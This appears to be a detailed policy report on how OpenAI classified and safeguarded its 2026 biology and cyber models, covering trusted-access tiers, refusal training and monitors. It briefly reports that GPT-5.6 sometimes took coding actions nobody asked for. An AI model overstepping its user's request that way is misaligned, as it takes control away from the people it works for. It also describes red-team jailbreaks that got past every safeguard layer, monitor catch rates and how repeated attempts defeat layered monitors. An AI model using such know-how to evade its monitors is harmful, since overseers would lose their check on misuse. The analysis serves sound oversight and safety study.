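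Extra training also raised the score. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of the model for vetted defenders, scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, a set of 869 known flaws that a model must turn into working attacks. The ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Some of the gain may have come from GPT-5.5-Cyber refusing less often.

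In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) said that the company had used its models to find and repair critical vulnerabilities in major browsers and operating systems, including the Linux kernel. OpenAI credited "our models" in general, so GPT-5.5 may not have found them all. Finding a vulnerability also falls far short of mounting an attack. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that the flawed code may not run in the version people use, or that an attacker may have no way to reach it.

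None of these later results shows GPT-5.5 breaking into many hardened systems unaided, and OpenAI was probably right to place it below Critical. But the test shows only that GPT-5.5 did not demonstrate this ability under the conditions OpenAI tried, which is a narrower claim than the one in OpenAI's summary.

### Newer models on the same tests

OpenAI soon had to replace some of its tests. For the GPT-5.6 models, it chose 63 harder capture-the-flag challenges because GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved them, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7%. It left the Cyber Range out of its list of cyber tests. It kept VulnLMP and again reported no functional exploit of critical severity. OpenAI described that result in almost the same words as it had for GPT-5.5, but added that Sol had gained controlled use of one flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to crash the program. OpenAI does not publish a VulnLMP score, so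 outsiders can't tell how much closer Sol is to Critical than GPT-5.5 was.

In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the 32-step attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. Neither model completed the 23-step attack on another network AISI had built with more defences, including antivirus software on every machine. Sol reached step 21 in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 reached it in one.

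By September, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first model at Critical in cybersecurity, had far surpassed the scores that supported GPT-5.5's classification. It averaged 59% on the long scenarios, compared with 26% for GPT-5.5, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. GPT-5.5 had scored 40.7% in CAISI's version of the test. On FrontierCyber, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges but, like GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, none of the Elite ones.

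## What safeguards does High require, and what did OpenAI apply in biology?

OpenAI may not release a model it treats as High until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It must also have security controls in place during development, since anyone who stole a copy of the model could run it without the released version's safeguards. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, METR said after testing the model in 2025 that if it had found serious risks just before release, the best time to protect the model from theft would already have passed.

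OpenAI attached no number to "sufficiently", so this decision too is a matter of judgement for SAG and the leadership.

### How SAG judges the safeguards

OpenAI's staff first list the plausible ways a planned release could lead to severe harm. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well those safeguards work, and a result the safeguards must achieve. They put all this into a Safeguards Report, along with an estimate of the remaining risk and any notable weaknesses in the evidence. In some circumstances, OpenAI can lower its requirements because of a rival's model.

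SAG can reach one of three findings:

- It is confident that the safeguards are sufficient, and recommends release.
- It needs further tests of the safeguards before it can decide.
- The safeguards are not sufficient, and it recommends stronger ones or a different kind of release, such as one to fewer people.

The list doesn't include advising against a release, although requiring safeguards that nobody knows how to build would have the same effect. SAG is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The leadership can then accept any remaining risk.

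OpenAI can make three kinds of claim about how it guards against malicious users. The first, robustness, is that users can't get dangerous help from the model because it refuses and resists jailbreaks. The second, usage monitoring, is that automated systems and human reviewers catch people before their misuse reaches an unacceptable scale. The third, trust-based access, is that OpenAI gives the model only to people it expects not to misuse it. OpenAI has to cover each plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of these claims, so it can drop a whole layer of protection if it thinks another is strong enough, as it later did with a biology model.

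Appendix C of the framework gives examples of safeguards and ways to test them. To support a claim of robustness, OpenAI might remove dangerous knowledge from the training data and measure how much effort testers need to break the model's refusals. For monitoring, it might measure how quickly staff respond to an alert, or how many accounts a tester can create before anyone notices. Trust-based access could involve identity checks and a gradual release to wider groups. OpenAI warned against treating these examples as a "definitive checklist", yet its rules for biology require safeguards "meeting High standard" and refer to the same appendix for that standard. An outsider therefore can't tell from the framework alone whether a particular set of safeguards would pass.

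The security controls are firmer, because OpenAI wrote that it "will require" them for High models. They include:

- giving staff only the access their jobs require, with multi-factor authentication and a log of who used what;
- several layers of defence, including encryption and separated networks;
- approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure;
- staff on call day and night to respond to security alerts;
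- regular audits by outside firms, with a public summary of the findings.

Most of these controls are ordinary good practice at any company with valuable secrets. OpenAI did not specify how strong an attacker the controls must keep out, and a criminal gang is much easier to keep out than a foreign intelligence service.

### The layers around the public models

OpenAI activated the safeguards it associates with High in biology when it released GPT-5.5. It had described them in detail in the August 2025 GPT-5 system card, which includes a public summary of the internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI excluded anything that might help an attacker from the summary.

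OpenAI designed these safeguards around both the novice in the definition of High and the expert who wants to create, modify or use a known threat. The specialists OpenAI consulted thought the expert case was worrying enough to guard against as well.

As the first layer of safeguards, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to refuse all help with turning biology into a weapon and never to give detailed, practical instructions on dual-use subjects, which matter to both medicine and weapons. The model can still give a student a general explanation of how viruses replicate, but it won't give a vaccine researcher step-by-step help modifying a virus. This is one reason OpenAI later built separate models for laboratories.

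The second layer is a pair of automated monitors. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which assesses whether the answer is dangerous and can block it before the user sees it. The system checks users' messages and the monitored model's use of outside tools and final answers. For GPT-5, it covered all traffic to the reasoning versions of the model.

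OpenAI also scans conversations for signs that someone is trying to create a biological threat. Experts in biological threats review suspicious accounts, and OpenAI can ban the users, try to stop them from returning under another name and, in extreme cases, tell the police.

Some developers build their own products on OpenAI's models through its API, the interface for other companies' software. When a dangerous request arrives through one of these apps, OpenAI may not know whether it came from the developer or from a user. OpenAI therefore introduced a field in which developers can give each user an identifier, so that it can block one person without cutting off the whole app. The field is optional at first, but after repeated harmful requests OpenAI recommends it, and may withdraw access from a developer who still declines. OpenAI can also delay an answer until the monitors have checked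 it, or ask developers for identity or payment details. Some customers have contracts under which OpenAI keeps none of the model's output. It still screens that output for biological danger, but has fewer records to review if it becomes suspicious later.

To protect the model's weights, OpenAI restricts who can access them, controls what data can leave its systems and watches for theft, including by its own staff. It was particularly concerned about versions it had trained not to refuse requests, which it needs for testing, because a thief would have no refusals to overcome.

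### How well the layers worked in tests

OpenAI first tested refusals in isolation. On difficult prompts written by biologists with PhDs, GPT-5's main reasoning model gave a safe answer 92.1% of the time, compared with 82.9% for o3. On prompts resembling the riskiest real traffic, the figures were 95.7% for GPT-5 and 89.9% for o3.

GPT-5 used the same monitors as ChatGPT agent, so the figures for them come from OpenAI's earlier tests for ChatGPT agent. The fast classifier recognised 96.0% of the biology conversations. The reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard test set, which included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version. About 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch more of the dangerous content. The share of false alarms is probably higher in everyday use, since nearly everyone who asks about biology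 has a good reason.

If the layers failed independently, roughly 1.5% of the difficult prompts would produce a dangerous answer that also got past both monitors. Someone who tried a hundred such prompts would have almost an 80% chance of getting at least one such answer, but would also set off the monitors about six times. The account bans are essential because the other layers cannot stop an attacker who is free to keep trying. The real risk could be lower than this estimate, because OpenAI chose hard examples for its tests, which makes the layers look weaker than they are in ordinary use. It could also be higher, because the failures may not be independent if a trick that works on the model also works on the monitors.

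OpenAI also had people attack the system. The testers included FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, and Gray Swan, which runs a platform where volunteers and professionals compete to break models. AISI had an advantage over any real attacker because OpenAI showed it the monitor's design and private reasoning.

| Testers of GPT-5 | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 biology PhDs under contract to OpenAI | About 380 hours over 10 days | 46 possible jailbreaks, 3 of which gave information of practical use for a weapon |
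| FAR.AI | 80 hours over a week | Several partial weaknesses, and one possible way past every layer that made the answers much worse |
| Gray Swan participants | 28,367 attempts | 277 successes against the model (0.98%) |
| AISI | Not stated | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which got past every layer |

OpenAI reported that the monitor would have blocked the three useful answers the PhDs obtained. OpenAI also checked 60 of the Gray Swan successes and found that the monitor would have blocked 58. It decided that the other two were harmless answers its graders had misjudged.

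AISI's result is the most serious, because its jailbreak defeated the whole system. OpenAI was still fixing the problem when it published the system card. It argued that anyone developing the same attack would have triggered many alerts and eventually lost their account. That argument is reasonable for an attacker working alone through one account, but weaker if one person develops the jailbreak and passes it to someone whose account has a clean record.

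OpenAI acknowledged that people might discover other universal jailbreaks after GPT-5's release. It justified releasing the model anyway largely by saying it expected that anyone using it to cause severe harm would need weeks or months of persistent questions, which would give OpenAI a chance to ban the user or patch the jailbreak. It also considered whether someone could collect harmless-looking information over many sessions and assemble it into something dangerous. It judged this risk low, citing a test in which novices had gained no significant help from the model with its safeguards on.

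OpenAI published less for GPT-5.5. Persistent expert testers could make the model itself fail, but the reasoning monitor identified the most important jailbreaks, and the final version of the system blocked every severe one that OpenAI had verified. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but little evidence of how many others remain, because OpenAI did not publish the number of testers, the hours they worked or the number of jailbreaks they found. SecureBio met inconsistent refusals, which suggests that the monitors were still needed.

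OpenAI made further changes with Astra in September 2026. It described the model as significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, and trained it to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users its systems had flagged as high risk. Such a model can refuse more requests from flagged users without becoming less useful to everyone else.

### The bug bounty

OpenAI also pays outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks in biology. A universal jailbreak is a single prompt that makes a model answer any dangerous question of a certain kind. It matters more than a jailbreak that works once, because someone trying to make a weapon would have dozens of questions and would otherwise need a new jailbreak for each.

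OpenAI's *Testing universal jailbreaks for biorisks in ChatGPT Agent* offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept the same prizes but required that the prompt not trigger moderation, so entrants had to get past the monitors as well as the model's refusals.

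OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened for applications on 23 April, the day the model came out. The top prize was again $25,000, but there were now five questions, all on biology, and no fixed prize for using several prompts. The bounty covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's application for programmers, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. Most people use the model elsewhere, so even if every attempt failed, the bounty would not fully test the safeguards in ChatGPT or the API.

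On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the prize to $50,000. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July, after which only GPT-5.6 was eligible.

Anyone can apply to the bounty, but OpenAI chooses the participants, who sign an agreement to keep their prompts, the model's answers and their findings secret. The secrecy is understandable, because a published universal jailbreak would help the people OpenAI wants to stop. However, OpenAI's July announcement did not even include the number of successful entries, which would not have helped attackers. OpenAI may have doubled the prize because nobody had won and it wanted more people to try, or because the first round had found serious problems. Without published results, the bounty shows that OpenAI is looking for universal jailbreaks but is not evidence that they are rare.

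### GPT-Rosalind: vetting in place of refusals

On 16 April 2026, ten days after Altman's interview, OpenAI announced GPT‑Rosalind, a model for biologists who need more help than its public models will give. OpenAI at first offered it only to approved business customers in the United States (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). The first organisations OpenAI worked with included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna.

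Applicants had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have good internal oversight, and keep the model in a secure system that only approved staff could use. OpenAI's *Request access* form requires an organisation to have a way for staff to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person responsible for safety. The organisation may give access only to people with a defined need and must remove it promptly when that need ends. The person applying must also pass a check of their government ID.

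GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which OpenAI placed at High and below Critical, followed on 3 June. SAG approved its safeguards, which differ a great deal from those on GPT-5.5:

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The public | Approved organisations |
| Requests for help with a biological weapon | Refuses | Refuses |
| Advanced dual-use biology | Keeps to general answers | Answers in detail |
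| Automatic blocking of dangerous answers | Yes | No |
| Review of suspicious activity | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI called trusted access the "primary safeguard" for the new model. The framework allows this because trust-based access is one of the three claims, and OpenAI needs only one for each route to harm. But the change removes much of the protection against someone OpenAI trusted by mistake. The model would still refuse requests about weapons, but a malicious scientist at an approved company could describe dangerous work as ordinary research. Automated classifiers might flag the conversation for review, though perhaps only after the scientist had the answer.

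This arrangement is easier to defend for a model at High than for one near Critical, because most people at an approved laboratory already have the training that a novice lacks. But GPT-Rosalind puts fewer restrictions on experts than any OpenAI public model does, so the finding that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is below Critical matters more than the same finding about GPT-5.5.

OpenAI "reserves the option" to monitor a customer more closely, ask for information, require security fixes, or narrow or revoke the customer's access, for reasons that include signs of weapons work, unauthorised users, unresolved security concerns and a change in how the customer uses the model. This wording does not commit OpenAI to revoking access in any particular case or within any particular time.

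Access to GPT-Rosalind has widened since April. In *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, OpenAI opened the updated model to eligible organisations worldwide and offered an OpenAI-run workspace to those without a large business account. On 11 September it ended the preview and made GPT-Rosalind a regular product, still only for approved organisations.

It has also divided the models into two tiers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and uses the 5.5 model with stricter monitoring. The Research tier includes a less closely monitored version of that model and, for a limited set of organisations, a newer one based on GPT-6. An organisation with Discovery access needs a second review to move to Research. Academic laboratories at American universities can also apply,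 but approval for one laboratory does not extend to the rest of the university. In both tiers, customers may use the models only for internal work and may not build them into products for outsiders.

The two tiers partly address the objection to GPT-Rosalind-5.5's original safeguards, because OpenAI no longer has to trust every customer equally. But each time OpenAI widens access, it has more organisations to vet, and more people inside them whom it has never met. OpenAI has not published how many organisations or users it has approved, or how often it has revoked access.

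### Biodefence: conditions and intentions

In May 2026 OpenAI extended GPT-Rosalind to people working on defences against epidemics and biological attacks. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes how the company pays for access for selected developers, who might build tools to detect outbreaks early or model how a disease spreads. Qualified groups worldwide can apply. Selected American government bodies and allied partners can also get access for public health and biodefence. The first partners included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which is studying possible treatments for new threats, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which wants to speed up vaccine development.

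OpenAI then published its biodefence plan on 4 June, in which it committed to strengthening society's resilience to biological threats, expanding trusted access, improving safeguards alongside capabilities, working with institutions that can test the tools, and sharing evidence. It wrote that people should judge its work by outcomes such as earlier warnings and faster responses. But the five commitments are best read as intentions, because OpenAI set no deadlines, budgets or targets that anyone could use to show it had broken them.

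One footnote more specifically excludes help with "dangerous gain-of-function research" from the approved uses, adopting the definition in an American executive order. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the dangerous kind might make a virus spread more easily. The exclusion would rule out some of the work that could lead to a Critical-level threat. However, OpenAI attached the footnote to a passage on early-warning systems. Because the plan is not a contract, the exclusion would bind a customer only if OpenAI also put it in the customer's terms.

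OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets binding terms for a related programme, in which vetted organisations use the company's ordinary models, not GPT-Rosalind. A customer may use the programme only for the research in its approved application. It must name someone to watch for insider threats, and must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. False information on the application form counts as a serious breach of contract. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund whenever it thinks necessary, and can change the terms with reasonable notice.

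## Who may use the cyber capabilities, and under what restrictions?

A chatbot that refused to look for security flaws would hinder almost everyone who writes software, because programmers need to find the flaws in their own code before an attacker does. Refusing to give step-by-step help with modifying a biological virus hinders a fairly small number of scientists. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". A company might ask this before repairing its website, and a thief might ask it about code stolen from the same company, so the model would see the same words and the same code in both cases.

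OpenAI therefore relies more on knowing who is asking. When it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April, it wrote that cyber risk "isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user, the evidence that the user can be trusted, and their level of access. It added that safeguards "cannot wait for a single future threshold", because people were already getting more out of existing models by running them for longer with better software around them. This fits a little awkwardly with the Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to thresholds, but OpenAI had already begun safety training specifically for cybersecurity with GPT-5.2, before it treated any model as High in that area.

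### How Trusted Access for Cyber works

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It warned that the model's monitors might interrupt legitimate security work while the company adjusted them. People who proved their identity would get fewer refusals from the ordinary models. Researchers and teams who needed more access could ask to join an invitation-only programme with more capable or more permissive models. OpenAI also offered $10 million in API credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

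In April, individuals could verify their identity on ChatGPT's website, while companies applied through an OpenAI account representative, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026). Companies can now apply inside OpenAI's products, but an administrator must submit the application, which identifies the company, names a contact and describes the planned work. OpenAI then checks the applicant's identity document and some basic facts about the business.

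The contract terms on OpenAI's application form for companies are much like those for biology research, and they also let OpenAI suspend access without a refund. A customer may give access only to its own staff who need it, and must report any suspected misuse immediately. If someone misuses the customer's access and a third party claims damages from OpenAI, the customer must pay, without the usual limits on its liability.

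This duty to pay gives a large company a strong financial reason to watch its employees, but it would hardly worry a criminal who had signed up through a shell company. Government bodies are exempt where the law forbids them to agree to it, but they face extra terms. They may use their version of the programme only for defensive work that supports an approved mission, and OpenAI explicitly bans offensive operations.

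The contract also prohibits "cyber abuse", which includes breaking into systems without permission, stealing passwords or data, making destructive software, and helping sanctioned groups. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, routinely do many of the same things. OpenAI allows such testing if the system's owner has authorised it, but a model often can't tell from the code it is working on whether the owner has done so.

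An identity check can establish that an applicant is a real person with a real employer, but not that the server they want to test belongs to that employer. In May, OpenAI wrote that wider access would require more confidence about which systems people were targeting and whether they had authority to do so. In June, it said it would work with companies to add details of those companies' systems to its safeguards. OpenAI says on the application form that it expects its checks on applicants, combined with its other safeguards, to reduce the risk of misuse substantially but not to prevent all of it.

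### GPT-5.4-Cyber and Mythos Preview

On 14 April OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added tiers for people willing to prove that they worked in cyber defence. Those in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused less often and could analyse compiled programs, the form in which companies usually ship software, without the source code. Defenders need this ability because malware rarely comes with its source code. An attacker could use it to look for flaws in commercial software whose source code is secret.

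OpenAI first offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted security companies, other organisations and researchers. It also warned that it might restrict use it could not observe, such as use through accounts for which it keeps no data or through another company's platform. In those cases OpenAI may not know who the user is or what they are trying to do, which would remove most of the benefit of vetting.

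Anthropic had released Mythos Preview a week earlier through a scheme called Project Glasswing. Claw Times, a small technology site, put the number of organisations given access at roughly 40. The two releases are not directly comparable, although Anthropic's seems more cautious and OpenAI's more generous. Mythos Preview was a new model with abilities that no public model had shown, while GPT-5.4-Cyber was a restricted, more permissive variant of a model that had been on sale to anyone since March.

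Mythos Preview is better compared with GPT-5.5, which came close to it in AISI's April tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public and relied on safeguards to block its most dangerous uses, whereas Anthropic relied mainly on withholding its model from almost everyone. A company with 40 customers can learn a good deal about each one, and a jailbreak is useful only to someone who already has access. But every hospital, town council and small software company outside the group is unable to use the model to defend itself, the objection OpenAI raised in its April action plan. A public release gives those defenders some help, but an attacker who gets past the safeguards has a model almost as good as the one Anthropic withheld.

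By late June, the Trump administration was also helping decide who could use the models. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration approved, and that Anthropic could again offer Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI said this kind of government approval should not become the long-term default.

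### The safeguards around GPT-5.5

Nine days before it released GPT-5.5, OpenAI predicted that versions of its existing cyber safeguards would be enough for its next, more powerful models, but it then strengthened them. It had concluded that two kinds of help would remove the most serious obstacles for an attacker: using agents to search for flaws on a large scale, and linking several flaws into a single attack. Both also help defenders, so OpenAI reserved them for members of Trusted Access.

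As a first safeguard, OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse requests that would clearly enable unauthorised or destructive acts, such as deploying malware or stealing credentials. It also tried to reduce needless refusals and long warnings. It tested the training on real conversations, with identifying details removed, and on invented ones covering dangerous situations that rarely come up. The tests included legitimate requests as well as forbidden ones, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

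Two automated monitors, a fast classifier and a slower reasoning model, then check conversations as they happen. OpenAI uses a similar pair for biology. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI set the reasoning model to block both kinds of help for users outside Trusted Access.

OpenAI also looks at each account's behaviour over time, because a series of ordinary requests can add up to an attack. Once an account passes a set level of risk, automated systems, and sometimes people, examine what the user has been doing and what they seem to intend. OpenAI can respond by:

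- monitoring the account more closely;
- blocking more of its requests;
- inviting the user to apply for Trusted Access;
- removing the most advanced cyber abilities;
- suspending or banning the account.

The invitation to apply makes sense because a person who keeps triggering the monitors may be a security researcher who has not yet applied. OpenAI called account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepted that it would flag some useful defensive work.

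On 24 April, the day after the release, OpenAI updated the system card with more information on API safeguards. The user identifiers it had introduced for biology also apply to cybersecurity. Customers that handle a lot of security work, or that sell coding tools, may also have to either let OpenAI keep material its classifiers flag as a severe cyber risk, so that staff can investigate it, or share information about the threats they see. Most customers, who have little to do with cybersecurity, keep their existing arrangements.

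OpenAI asked advisers from its Cyber Frontier Risk Council where these restrictions might do more harm than good. They thought the public should keep access to much vulnerability research if it involved the user's own systems, open-source software or a lab environment, and produced something defensive, such as a test that a fix works. They considered some advanced work too sensitive for the public but important for verified defenders, including the emergency teams that respond to major cyber incidents.

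### What outside testers found

AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. The jailbreak produced forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in longer tasks where the model worked as an agent.

OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. A configuration problem in the version it gave AISI prevented AISI from verifying that the final version worked. OpenAI wrote in reply that it "remains committed to working with UK AISI on safeguards". The system card gives no date for another test.

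Other outside experts also attacked the safeguards, and OpenAI used their findings to improve them. It reported that the final version blocked every severe jailbreak it had verified "from these campaigns". OpenAI described AISI's test separately, so this claim may not cover AISI's jailbreak. OpenAI did not say whether it had checked that the final version blocked that jailbreak too. The Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards sufficient, and the Preparedness Framework does not require an outsider to agree.

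Six hours of expert work is well within the means of a criminal gang, let alone a foreign intelligence service. The weakness is also more serious in cybersecurity than it would be in biology, where OpenAI was counting on weeks or months of questions in which to notice and ban an attacker. A cyberattack can be over much sooner. Even AISI's 32-step attack would take a human expert only about 20 hours, and a model that could do it would probably be faster.

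AISI showed only that it could get the answers, not that it could keep an account open while using them against real targets. An attack on hundreds of organisations would generate a lot of suspicious traffic, which OpenAI's account reviews might catch even if the monitors missed the individual requests. But outsiders could not assess those reviews from anything OpenAI published.

### GPT-5.5-Cyber

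On 7 May OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. A source familiar with the model described its abilities as roughly on par with Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). That mostly reflects how capable GPT-5.5 already was. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company trained the preview mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to beat ordinary GPT-5.5 on every test.

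OpenAI illustrated the levels of access with requests about a critical flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. React's developers had published details of the flaw in December 2025. One request was for a working demonstration of the flaw, which a defender could use to check that a repair worked. The next was to try the attack on a live server.

| Access | Intended for | Demonstrating the flaw | Trying it on a live server |
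|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | Refuses, or offers safer help such as a scanner for affected versions | Not shown |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Most verified defenders | Writes a demonstration with instructions | Refuses, and offers checks that do not attack the server |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A small group with specialised, authorised work | Not shown | Writes the attack and tries it on a local test system |

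The middle level seems well chosen, because most defenders need to know whether an attack would work and can test this on a copy of their own system. The example for GPT-5.5-Cyber is less reassuring, because the request named a server but included no evidence that the user owned it or had permission to attack it. At this level, OpenAI relied on its earlier vetting, the customer's contract and later monitoring to ensure the work was authorised.

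OpenAI also had to make sure that only the people it had vetted could use their accounts. Stealing a security researcher's password could be easier than developing a jailbreak, and would give the thief access to a model that refused fewer requests. From 1 June, OpenAI required individuals using its most capable and permissive cyber models to turn on login protection that resists phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away a password. Organisations could instead declare that their own login systems had similar protection.

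The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber came out on 22 June, still only for approved defenders. This time OpenAI had trained it to be more capable as well as more permissive. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws in open-source software, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI called this the highest score it had measured from a single model. On SEC-bench Pro, which tests long searches for flaws in complex software, it scored 69.8%, compared with 63.1% for GPT-5.5. Both gains were modest, and smaller than its gain on ExploitGym, which tests turning known flaws into working attacks. Even so, the access limits now restricted some additional skill to approved defenders, as well as the lack of refusals.

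By then Trusted Access was part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider set of security products. Over the previous month, the company had set up access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and European Union institutions. It also let selected security companies, including Cisco and CrowdStrike, use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in the products they sell, which its normal terms forbid. Only the partners have direct access to the model. A small business could benefit from it without OpenAI vetting the business, but OpenAI depends on the partner to notice misuse by customers.

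### Daybreak Blue and Red

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders still found that leading models refused too much of their work. OpenAI responded on 10 August with two new access tiers. Daybreak Blue, meant for most defenders, gave access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the monitors that block cyber requests. Daybreak Red gave access to specialised models, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI rated High, below Critical.

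OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes figures for how often each option answered a set of advanced requests, such as linking flaws into an attack or getting round a login system:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

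Removing the monitors made almost no difference to these requests, because the model itself had learned to refuse them. This is mildly reassuring about the public version, since someone who got past only the monitors would still face those refusals. It is little evidence of how well the model would resist a jailbreak like AISI's, which gets the model itself to answer. The figures mean that Blue is useful to defenders mainly for more routine work, which this test did not measure. They also show how much GPT-5.5-Cyber still refused, even though OpenAI offered it only to people it had vetted.

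At 95%, the safeguards now rely very little on refusals. In OpenAI's published examples, only GPT-5.6-Cyber completed a request for a tool that gets past a Mac's password store to read a browser's saved cookies. Criminals use stolen cookies to take over accounts, but a company's own testers might use the tool to show that its staff were vulnerable. In May, OpenAI had listed credential theft among the activities its safeguards would still block for members of Trusted Access. In Daybreak Red, the ban seems to depend much more on the contract and monitoring.

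OpenAI tightened the controls on users at the same time. From 1 September, it required all individual account holders to log in with a hardware security key, a small device they must have with them. It also urged customers to use a mode in which a separate check reviews risky actions before the model takes them, partly in case the model did something the user had not intended.

### The rules at the end of November 2026

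OpenAI has kept the two tiers, but a customer's tier no longer has the same effect on every model. OpenAI listed the following rules in late November:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
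| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing customers only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval needed |

Blue membership therefore brings less than it did in August, when it applied to OpenAI's best public model. A defender with Blue who chooses GPT-6.2 Astra gets the same safeguards as any other customer. In August, OpenAI offered both tiers to approved individuals. It now accepts applications for Red only from organisations, though a few individuals have access as an exception. Adults can still apply for Blue on their own.

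After approval, an administrator still has to choose which staff or projects can use Daybreak. In OpenAI's main coding app, the user must then turn it on, because it is off by default. These steps should mean fewer people use a less restricted model by accident. Buying a large contract does not guarantee approval, and ordinary members may not resell their access or build it into a product for outsiders. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from the API on 1 February 2027.

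The strictest conditions apply to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November. An organisation in Daybreak Red needs a second approval to use it, and OpenAI must verify the organisation's security arrangements. API requests must come from approved network addresses, so a stolen key alone would not give access from elsewhere. Customers whose data OpenAI does not retain must set up a separate form of safety processing before using the model.

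OpenAI has also begun to address permission through training. Its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay "within the scope that researchers set". If this works, a tester with authority over three servers can leave the model to work without worrying that it will access a fourth. The training does not help when a researcher lies about the scope, so OpenAI still has to decide which researchers to trust.

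## What happened when later models came closer to Critical?

GPT-5.6, OpenAI's next flagship after GPT-5.5, came in three versions: Sol, the most capable; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 to a small group on 26 June, at the US government's request, and released it to the public on 9 July.

OpenAI treated all three versions as High in both biology and cybersecurity. GPT-5.5 had the same classification and was released to the public without a government-approved preview, so the Preparedness Framework did not require the staged release, which was the US government's idea.

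OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls the models a meaningful step up in cybersecurity but places them below Critical. Sol and Terra could find flaws and build parts of exploits, but in OpenAI's tests they could not carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by themselves. OpenAI also found that during coding work, GPT-5.6 rarely went beyond what a user wanted but was more likely to do so than GPT-5.5, sometimes by taking actions nobody had asked for.

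OpenAI kept the models at the same level but strengthened their safeguards. It estimated that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Sol and Terra also had activation classifiers, which monitor a model's internal activity as it writes and can stop an answer partway through. OpenAI argued that a broad release would help defenders because GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at using them in real attacks. It warned that this advantage might shrink as models improved.

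### The Hugging Face incident

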